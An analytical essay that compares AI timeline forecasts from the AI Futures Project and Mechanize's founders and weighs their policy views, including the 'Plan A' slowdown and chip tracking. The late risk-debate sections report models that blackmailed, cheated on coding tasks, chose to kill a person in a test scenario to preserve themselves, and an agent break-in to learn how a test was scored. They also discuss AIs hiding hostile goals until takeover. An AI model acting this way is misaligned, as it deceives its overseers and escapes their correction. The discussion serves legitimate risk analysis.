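With the last estimate, 9% would be enough. But 9% is probably too high, because it assumes that research effort grows as much as staff output, and research also needs compute. If labor makes up a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from company budgets, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. That is below every threshold in the table. The authors' conclusion about 2026 therefore looks fairly safe, though the effect could be much larger for the most recent points than the average over all 16.

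### What could weaken the loops

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could become bottlenecks: human labor, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, data, and training compute. A bottleneck in any of them would lower the elasticities as AI improves, so a loop could pass the threshold and later fall back below it.

A narrower version of the problem arises when AI is good at improving only some algorithms. If a company splits its compute evenly between two processes, and AI eliminates the compute needed for the first, efficiency doubles but then stops rising until AI can improve the second process too. The authors call this a growth spurt. They think AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new models.

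OpenAI has released one figure on compute for AI researchers. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI finds the agents much more useful than before. It is also a large increase in research effort, and if algorithms do not improve correspondingly faster, the returns to research are lower than AI 2027 assumed.

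Two economic feedback loops could work in the other direction. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and it also generates more data. The authors left both loops out of their calculation because they expect them to be slower, though they say a company such as Anthropic is already benefiting from them. Local opposition to data centers could weaken the first loop. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

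### A higher level or a faster rate

Ramez Naam thinks the evidence from 2026 shows that AI is contributing more to research but that the rate of progress hasn't changed. Wiblin gives an example of how that can happen. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a year of the researcher's doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. Such tools made researchers far more productive, but overall progress stayed roughly constant because the remaining problems were harder.

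The AI Futures Project expects an acceleration that would not be visible yet. It measures coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and extends the trend in uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today and thinks an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. The added part would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months at his estimate of five months per doubling. In the project's full model, the trend is roughly exponential until AI gets close to that point, and then it speeds up.

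The five-month estimate rests on little data. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Mythos Preview seven months later. The uplift above 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgment. Only the first survey was limited to heavy users of Claude Code. If the true uplift for Sonnet 4.5 had been 1.5, there would have been only 2.6 doublings.

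A rough calculation shows why the capabilities index cannot yet distinguish between the two readings. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI doubles coding speed, their output rises by a third. If labor and compute matter equally, research then goes about 15% faster, and since software accounts for about half of AI progress, overall progress goes about 8% faster. The index would rise by 16 points a year instead of 15, a difference too small to notice. If AI made coding 20 times faster, the same assumptions would give 18 points a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold speedup of research would give about 45.

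Before then, the uplift itself is easier to check. By Kokotajlo's numbers, it should reach 3 in early 2027 and 5 by mid-2027. Enthusiastic staff will probably overstate it in surveys. METR's study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

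## How have both sides' forecasts changed since April 2025?

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts several times since *AI 2027* came out. In 2025 they moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them part of the way back. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett have said much less, and the only new forecast any of them seems to have given in 2026 is a twenty-year range.

### Later dates in 2025

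The AI Futures Project forecasts two main milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which replaced the slightly more demanding superhuman coder of *AI 2027*. The other is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project calls AGI when it compares its forecasts over time. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lays out the project's past forecasts, and the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) changes the dates again. The medians below are for when AI becomes able to do the work, and they include the forecasters' adjustments to their models' output.

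| Forecaster | When stated | Superhuman coder | Automated Coder | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | | | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2025 | | | End of 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | | | About 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | | Late 2029 | December 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | 2030 | | 2031 |
| Lifland | July 2025 | | | 2033 |
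| Lifland | November 2025 | | | 2035 |
| Lifland | January 2026 | | Early 2032 | January 2035 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |

The project said only that in April 2026 both men's AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier, so each man's last AGI date is his January figure minus 18 months.

When the new model came out at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported a retreat. The Guardian's headline said that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that such articles had compared the new medians with 2027, the single most likely year in the old forecast. Some had also credited Kokotajlo with dates from the project's website, which used Lifland's estimates by default. In the nine months to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved two and a half years later and Lifland's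 three and a half, if a forecast that gave only a year is counted as the middle of that year. These are large changes for nine months, though smaller than the headlines suggested.

Much of the change in Lifland's forecast came from finding mistakes in his own work. In July 2025 he added two years because of corrections to the original timelines model and because of "downlift", presumably METR's finding that summer that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In November he added two more after seeing early results from the AI Futures Model. His dates moved later even though AI's measured time horizons, the benchmark he relied on, were growing at least as fast as the old model had assumed.

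In February 2025, before AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him that an AI could score well on benchmarks and still be far from able to do the job. He said events such as the slowdown in pre-training had probably shaped his intuitions too. In August he moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, and in November he said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

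In January 2026 Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the new model's date, and AGI about a year and a half earlier. His AGI date was earlier because the model left out AI's effect on chip research and on the wider economy. Erdil and Besiroglu think broad automation will eventually make growth explode, and Lifland counts the same process as a reason for AGI to come sooner.

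### Earlier dates in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. The project attributed the change mainly to METR's time horizons. It switched to METR's new set of tasks, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland). Part of that reduction came from the switch in tasks, which by itself made past progress look faster.

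Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new pace. So more than a third of the shift in his forecast probably came from his judgment about how long a task has to be, which no benchmark can check.

The AI Futures Project had two further reasons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by early February. Some researchers at AI companies whom the project respects also kept saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research would arrive sooner than the project expected. The project gave their views only a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one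 would arrive by then, so some of them expecting one must be slight evidence for it.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and made a larger change to its method. It no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, so it added two other ways of estimating the date. One extends the growth in coding uplift, which gives about May 2028 using Kokotajlo's figures if the growth doesn't speed up. The other relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, or about one year's progress, but the group expects this to slow and uses five- to sevenfold a year as the current rate.

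All three methods gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs without working out the answers, and made him somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the uplift and revenue figures both draw heavily on Anthropic. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned toward answers they already believed, and Lifland had seen results from a simpler version of the uplift method before he set his own values.

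Two of the forecasters pushed the model's dates later. Lifland did so partly to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet. He made the same adjustment in 2025, and he now thinks the date he chose then looks more accurate than the model's. He also thought a shortage of good training data might slow progress more than the model assumes. Mechanize was founded to remove that bottleneck, though Lifland gives it a much smaller role than the founders do. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

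The August update also clarified that the forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a law or a deliberate pause that delayed AGI would not count against them. The project had previously implied that it allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. It is therefore hard to say how much of the small change in August reflects new evidence. The forecasts are also harder to compare with Erdil's forecast of 2045, because his partly reflects deployment.

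### How the authors grade *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo checks a scenario by writing it in detail, waiting to see whether events roughly follow it, and then measuring how fast they are doing so. In April 2026 the project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In August it estimated 70 to 90%, depending on the choice of measures and how they are averaged.

The two grades are not quite comparable. For the second, the authors dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores and late-2025 computing power, and started grading the research speedup from AI inside the companies separately from the speedup available to the public.

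Uplift is the measure furthest behind the scenario, partly because the AI 2027 authors now think AI was helping less when the scenario began than they had estimated. They say their biggest error was their forecast of public concern. Surveys show little growth in the share of people who see AI as a major problem, though the authors suspect that they picked a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent than it did a year ago.

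The AI 2027 authors were pleased with their forecasts for early 2026, which the scenario titled "Coding Automation", but much less so with those for the middle of the year. The scenario had China's leadership recognizing AI's importance, merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power, and the authors have seen no sign of this. Its forecast of the technical gap was closer, with Chinese models predicted to be about six months behind the best American ones. They are about seven months behind on the capabilities index. The scenario also had OpenBrain secure against crime syndicates and disgruntled employees by now. The authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached that level, since neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

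The AI Futures Project calculates that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. The superhuman coder is somewhat harder to reach, and the scenario has it arriving 23 months after publication. Stretching those 23 months in proportion gives an arrival around the end of May 2027 at 90% of the scenario's pace, November 2027 at 75%, and mid-2028 at 60%.

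The grading provides little evidence about the part of the story Erdil disputes, the nine months from automated coding to superintelligence. If reality has been moving at 75% of the scenario's speed, the first 16 months brought it to about April 2026 in the story, almost a year before coding is fully automated. Up to that point, *AI 2027* mostly continues trends that were already visible in 2025, so a forecaster could get all of it right and still be wrong about the later acceleration.

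### What the Mechanize founders have said since

The founders' statements use several milestones, and only two of them, both from Erdil and Besiroglu, are about AI being able to do remote work. Where they gave a number of years, the dates count from the year they spoke.

| Forecaster | When stated | 99% of the remote jobs of 2023 (able to) | Everything that can be done remotely (able to) | All labor, including physical work | Very widespread automation (used) |
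|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Late 2023 | 2063 | | | |
| Erdil | March 2025 | | Maybe 2055 | | |
| Erdil | April 2025 | | About 2045 | | |
| Besiroglu | April 2025 | | About 2040 | | |
| The three founders | June 2025 | | | 2035–2055 | |
| Besiroglu | 2026 | | | | 2036–2056 |

The June 2025 range comes from *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, a second-hand summary of the founders' New York Times interview, so the exact wording may not be theirs. The Star reprinted the interview as *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), which describes the founders as believing they can eventually automate most white-collar jobs.

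Besiroglu gave the most recent forecast on a panel at Stanford's business school in 2026. According to Stanford GSB's *Stanford Leadership Forum Showcases Lessons from the Global to the Local*, he expected automation to advance gradually for about five years and then accelerate, with "very widespread automation" probably following in one to three decades. He also said AI would take a couple of decades to do everything a software engineer does.

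Besiroglu's range is nearly the same as the one from the summer before and includes 2040, his date for remote work, so it doesn't show a move in either direction. His prediction of five gradual years is more useful because people can check it. If an Automated Coder arrives in 2028 and AGI a year later, as Kokotajlo expects, Besiroglu's forecast will have failed by 2031, whatever happens in the decades after that.

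Neither Erdil nor Barnett appears to have published a new date in 2026. Erdil admitted that his forecasts had been too pessimistic but gave no new year, so 2045 remains his latest figure. Barnett's latest forecast is from spring 2025, when he estimated that AI would have the abilities needed for very rapid economic growth in 10 to 15 years.

### Other forecasters moved at the same time

Other forecasters made similar changes to the AI Futures Project's. FutureSearch plotted how median forecasts changed among people who had published at least two forecasts with some measure of their uncertainty. During 2025, everyone who changed their date except Benjamin Todd moved it later, including Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

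The chart is meant to show when most purely cognitive work could be automated better, faster and more cheaply than people can do it. Its author admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters, and he rounds every forecast to one of four dates. The chart is therefore a poor guide to how far apart the forecasters are, though it shows reasonably well which way they moved. Erdil and Besiroglu have the latest dates on it, but the 2026 count covers only people who revised their forecasts.

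Several people changed their minds within weeks. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and was praising them two months later. Wiblin recorded a video explaining why experts' timelines had grown longer, but they were already getting shorter by the time he published it. Cotra and Redwood Research also revised their forecasts sharply in early 2026, and Redwood described its guesses as rather unstable on reflection.

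The forecasters' shared change of direction is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. They read one another and watch the same few measurements, and some defer openly to others, as Kokotajlo did on the uplift doubling time. FutureSearch's author also argues that forecasters who can predict which way they will move next should move now, and he felt he could predict the direction. The 2026 reversal might mean that they were all responding sensibly to the evidence, or that they give too much weight to the latest results. It is hard to tell which after only one reversal.

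### Why a year of results moved the two sides differently

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the group AI Digest, reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
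| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Epoch AI says this need not be surprising, because someone can have a late date either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. It gives Lifland and Erdil as an example of people who disagree about how well benchmarks reflect real work.

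Lifland's preferred method in 2025 started from RE-Bench. By the end of that year, the best model scored above the human experts, though on only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, so that part of his forecast was on track. But RE-Bench scores don't measure how long it will take to close the further gaps he included in his forecast. Erdil could accept every benchmark result from 2025 without changing his date.

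The survey can't be used to judge how well someone with Erdil's dates would have done, because hardly any respondents shared them. Half expected human-level machines by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040.

Revenue should have been harder for Patel to set aside, because he had used it as evidence himself. After correcting the survey's outdated starting figure, Epoch AI finds that the three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, so even respondents who expected it to triple would have been well short. Patel had written that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this view, but notes that revenue growth is evidence against it.

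Both sides now base their forecasts partly on revenue, but they disagree about when its growth will slow. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for current growth is sixfold a year. If Anthropic's reported run rate of about $65 billion in July 2026 kept growing that fast, it would reach Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion in late 2029. The project doesn't predict this, because it also expects growth to slow, and it uses revenue only to forecast when coding will be automated. But Erdil's 2045 forecast depends heavily on a slowdown that had not begun by late 2026.

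### How far apart they are now

The two sides' closest milestones are the AI Futures Project's AGI and Erdil's AI that can do everything remote workers do. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was about 17 years earlier than Erdil's, and Lifland's was about 14 years earlier. The gaps shrank to roughly 14 and 10 years by January 2026, then widened to about 16 and 12 by April 2026. Erdil's date did not change, so these shifts came entirely from changes in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

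These changes are small compared with those before 2025. In 2023, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts for a slightly easier milestone were 36 years apart, and Erdil has since moved much of the way toward Kokotajlo's. Lifland also used to expect a longer wait. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, partly because he suspected that people who already expected it soon were more likely to be drawn to AI safety. He moved to 2050 the next year, after badly underestimating how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and to 2031 by the time *AI 2027* appeared.

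Kokotajlo's AGI median was a little over three years away in April 2025, and it was still that far away a year later. Lifland's date for automated coding is back at 2030, where it started, although it now refers to the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. His AGI date is still about two years later than it was in April 2025. He now expects about three years between automated coding and AGI instead of one, which brings him closer to Erdil's view of how quickly AI will automate other work once it can code.

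The two sides may no longer disagree much about coding itself. The Mechanize founders expect AI to write nearly all code soon, which is compatible with an Automated Coder in 2028 or 2030, though none of them has given a year. Once there is an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo expects it to take about one more year until AI can do everything else a software engineer does, and Lifland expects about three. In 2026, Besiroglu still expected that to take a couple of decades.

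## Why do both sides expect automation yet disagree about slowing AI down?

Different forecasts explain only part of the disagreement about policy. Someone who expects AI to take over remote work in the 2040s has less reason to hurry a treaty than someone who expects it around 2029. But Mechanize's founders want automation to come sooner, while the AI Futures Project wants governments to hold superintelligence back by ten years. Their advice also depends on how dangerous they think AI is, what they think governments can enforce and whose lives they count, and they could change their minds about any of these without changing their forecasts.

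### Mechanize's case for speed

In October 2025, six months after Mechanize's widely criticized launch, its founders explained why they were building AI to replace workers. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, because each invention depends on earlier ones and whoever adopts a useful one gains an advantage. The founders give two examples. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886, on different continents, and the Aztecs and the Spanish, separated for over 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and the concept of zero.

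The founders also considered technologies that governments seem to have stopped. They say America could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job about as cheaply, but countries kept building nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Human cloning has been possible for only about a generation, and it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. The founders expect AI to bring large gains quickly, so they think nobody can prevent it. They also expect AI that replaces workers to win out over AI that helps them, because it can work without people present. Someone has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms on their own.

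Mechanize's founders give evidence for a weaker claim than the one in their title. They accept that governments may be able to delay a technology, and deny only that governments can give it up for good. Their advice also assumes that the timing can change. If Mechanize can bring automation forward, a government can probably push it back. If nobody can change the date much, Mechanize does little harm, but also does little to bring forward the benefits its founders promise.

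The failed restrictions they cite mostly involved things that were easy to copy. People smuggled designs for British textile machines abroad in the 19th century, and encryption software spread over the internet in the 1990s despite American controls. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, which makes them more like the materials for a nuclear weapon. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first test, although nuclear agreements have not abolished them.

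Most of the criticism was of the determinism. Luke Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that societies can still develop some technologies before others. Jan Kulveit objected in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the founders ignore the possibility that humanity could become better coordinated, and called the essay what you get when "smart people do evil things". Even if Kulveit is right about the long run, that coordination won't exist by 2029, so for policy it matters more whether two governments can agree for about a decade.

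The founders' second argument, which doesn't depend on the first, is that full automation is good and that delaying it to keep human labor relevant would be a mistake. They expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today. The cures are the most important part of their case, because they mean that some people would die sooner if automation were delayed.

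### From two endings to one plan

The AI Futures Project made no recommendations in *AI 2027*, and critics complained about that. In the hopeful ending, the company stops at a crucial moment and switches to a safer design. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi (2026) compares this to a desperate last throw in a football game. The ending showed that things could go well but didn't explain how to make that happen.

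The AI Futures Project published its proposal, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026. Like *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year story, but it describes what the group thinks should happen. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the US and China agree to slow down and it arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the message as saying that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The Mechanize founders would agree that people can't prevent it.

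Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan in an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments would ban runaway intelligence explosions, and AI companies would publish everything about how they train their models. Other companies and countries could then catch up, so no single company or president would control the strongest AI. The parties should also be able to undo the build-up of computing power if the deal collapses.

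AI would keep improving in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a limit on AI ability that both countries raise at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. For several years, huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably has the values its makers intend. Because the AIs might not be trustworthy, they stay in guarded data centers whose network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, the pause continues.

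This differs greatly from the few-month slowdown in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that a few months would probably not be enough, and that even ten years probably would not be if people did all the research.

He doesn't expect governments to follow the plan. He and his colleagues give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance. If the plan is followed, he still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse, including sabotaging China's AI projects to gain time, spending America's lead over China on safety work, and simply racing. The authors have some sympathy for a complete shutdown but think it would be hard to agree on and unlikely to last.

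### A slowdown faster than the other side's forecast

Events move fast in Plan A even with the slowdown. World output grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, before the governments limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. Everyone else lives on a citizen's dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, adjusted for falling prices.

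Besiroglu's 2026 forecast put very widespread automation between 2036 and 2056. The AI Futures Project's cautious scenario therefore automates work at least as early as one of Mechanize's founders expects it to happen without a treaty. Its economy also grows nearly three times as fast as the 30% a year that he and Erdil call explosive. Astral Codex Ten makes this point to people who want faster progress, arguing that those who had hoped for a cancer cure by 2050 would get one by 2035 under the plan.

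If Besiroglu is right about the dates, the ceiling in Plan A would hardly matter for years because AI would be below it anyway, but the inspections, licenses and loss of trade secrets would start at once. Many of the plan's critics object on these grounds. According to thezvi, the loudest objection was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to make sacrifices to delay it. That argument supports leaving AI alone, but not speeding it up as Mechanize wants to do.

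Kokotajlo came close to Mechanize's view in his interview when he said it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. Mechanize's founders also want AI to automate ordinary jobs throughout the economy. But they sell AI laboratories software engineering practice tasks for AI models, so for now they are speeding up the automation that Kokotajlo most wants to delay.

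### How many chances to correct a mistake?

In November 2025, the founders published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to the argument that AI will kill everyone. It addressed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long advocated stopping the development of superintelligence. The response was not aimed at the AI 2027 authors, though they share many of Yudkowsky and Soares's fears.

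Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favored having children but produced people who like ice cream, so they think training will produce AIs with goals that nobody could predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what a person learns, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They say training is closer to how a child learns. For example, a child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

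They also dispute the evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's online appendix, which includes one model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. They say these failings are rare and recognizably human, and so don't suggest alien motives. This is a fair reply on that point, but it isn't very reassuring about safety, because a person who blackmails and cheats would be dangerous with enough power. Millions of copies of one model would also share its faults, while people with such faults are usually outnumbered by people without them.

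The founders' most important argument is that companies make technologies safe by releasing them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. This process made OpenAI's models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any single solution to alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this method fails once AI can defeat humanity, because people then get only one try. The founders answer that power is a matter of degree. They point out that nobody can simply shut down Microsoft, yet Microsoft can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend some time in that middle range too, where people will be able to correct them.

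How long they stay in that range depends on the speed of the takeoff. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. A company that needs two months to find a fault, retrain its model and check the result would get four rounds of correction in that time, compared with sixty over ten years. The founders are right that only an instantaneous change would leave no time at all, but four rounds may be far too few. Microsoft is also an odd comparison, because it is made up of people who live under the law and can refuse to do what the company asks.

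A slow takeoff helps only if people can see the AI's faults. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't learn from each incident, as OpenAI would learn from its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He answered that a smart AI with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to, so people would see no fault to correct. He also expects that companies will have to stop and redo training runs several times on the way to superintelligence, which alone would take more than a few months.

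The founders think it implausible that today's AIs are hiding hostile motives. They write that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting. A commenter on *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* objected that AIs may not try to escape or take over if they don't believe they could. If so, their good behavior now is weak evidence of how they will behave later.

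The founders are right that almost any good behavior would fit that reply. But researchers can test part of it by putting a model in a situation where misbehaving looks likely to work. One case in the appendix came from roughly this kind of test, an invented Anthropic scenario in which several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. The July 2026 break-in was apparently an attempt to learn how a test was scored, not a plot against humanity. That is close to the reward cheating that the founders themselves list as a plausible danger, though it went much further than cheating on a coding exercise.

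The evidence so far does not justify the founders' confidence that AIs won't turn on people, or confidence that they will. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that they would under current conditions. The founders give no probability, but they write as if it were very small. No measurement shows which view is closer to the truth, because today's models cannot yet do what Kokotajlo fears.

He also has reasons to slow down that don't depend on AI disobeying anyone. On Lawfare's podcast he ranked the dangers of building superintelligence:

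1. people losing control of AI
2. too much power in a few hands
3. a third world war
4. the loss of jobs
5. terrorists with biological weapons

A perfectly obedient superintelligence would make the second danger worse, since it might let the head of one company control the government. China and Russia might attack to prevent that. Neither of the founders' two essays deals with these dangers, and better alignment would not remove them.

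### Could two rivals enforce it?

Plan A relies on tracking chips, so that neither country has to trust the other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The two governments would order these companies and factories to sell only to licensed buyers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they comply. They would find chips already sold by looking for very large data centers and following sales records, then move those chips to sites open to inspection. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of the chips already sold.

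The cost of monitoring looks manageable. Rodriguez and Cox put it at single-digit billions of dollars for the first hardware, then 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data center. The world spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, so that share would come to $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The technology would take another year or two to develop.

Ordinary devices do not yet offer much of a way around AI chip regulation. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers working together, which no government could organize secretly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that the largest training run spread over many locations has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices.

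The hidden 1.5% is a bigger problem. A reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently by one of the plan's authors, says a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that each leading lab had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal AIs for its research, because inspectors monitor what those AIs do. The authors expect such a project to take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

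That estimate seems to depend on the deal slowing progress in algorithms as well as the growth of data centers. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a secret project would make up a thirtyfold shortage of compute in about three years (3³ = 27). In the story, the laboratories were only about a year from superintelligence when the deal began. Slower research would lengthen that time, but Plan A also requires companies to publish their discoveries, which the secret project could read.

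Publishing is the most disputed part of the plan. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favors openness because researchers could learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them. Open research would also let other people check what values a company puts into its AIs. But a commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2040* worried that newly published methods could make models that anyone can already download dangerously capable. The plan is meant to be reversible, and another commenter pointed out that nobody can take a discovery back once it is public.

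The deal also has to last. The US and Russia kept limits on their nuclear weapons for decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran survived barely two years. If a deal on AI failed after several years, the race would resume with 10 to 100 times as much compute as when it stopped, and the intelligence explosion would be even faster. Under Plan A, the data centers built since the deal would be destroyed if the deal failed, and this threat is supposed to discourage cheating. It works only if each government believes the other would carry it out. A shutdown that let chip factories keep growing would have the same weakness, without the benefit of stronger AI in the meantime.

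Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he has in mind to that between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when their officials coordinated constantly even as the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. The comparison shows that enemies can work together without trust, but they were fighting a country that had already attacked them. AI has not yet given Washington and Beijing a shared experience like that. His argument from self-interest is stronger. An AI that nobody can control first threatens the country that builds it, whereas nuclear weapons hardly threaten their owner. A government that believes this has a reason to slow down even if its rival might gain a little. The founders' historical examples don't include a technology that threatens its builder in this way.

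### The same date with different advice

A rough calculation shows how much depends on these beliefs. Suppose everyone agrees that superintelligence could arrive in 2030 and that a deal could postpone it to 2040. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during the delay. If AI could have saved half of them, 300 million people would die who could have been saved. This calculation illustrates the founders' argument about cures, but the figures are not theirs.

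On the other side is the chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody. If p is the chance of one without the delay and q the chance with it, the expected losses among the 8 billion people now alive are

without the delay: p × 8 billion
with the delay: 300 million + q × 7.7 billion.

The table gives four combinations of beliefs, with invented probabilities. The last row also counts 100 billion future people, roughly as many as have ever lived, who would never be born if a catastrophe happened.

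| Belief | Chance of catastrophe without / with delay | Expected loss without delay (millions) | Expected loss with delay (millions) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is fairly safe | 3% / 1% | 240 | 377 | No delay |
| AI is dangerous and the deal holds | 20% / 10% | 1,600 | 1,070 | Delay |
| AI is dangerous and the deal probably collapses | 20% / 25% | 1,600 | 2,225 | No delay |
| AI is fairly safe and future people count | 3% / 1% | 3,240 | 1,377 | Delay |

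The date of superintelligence is the same in every row, but the advice changes three times. If only people now alive count, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about four percentage points. If future generations count equally, a fraction of a percentage point is enough. Someone who counts only people now alive could therefore accept Kokotajlo's dates, think catastrophe much less likely than he does, and side with Mechanize.

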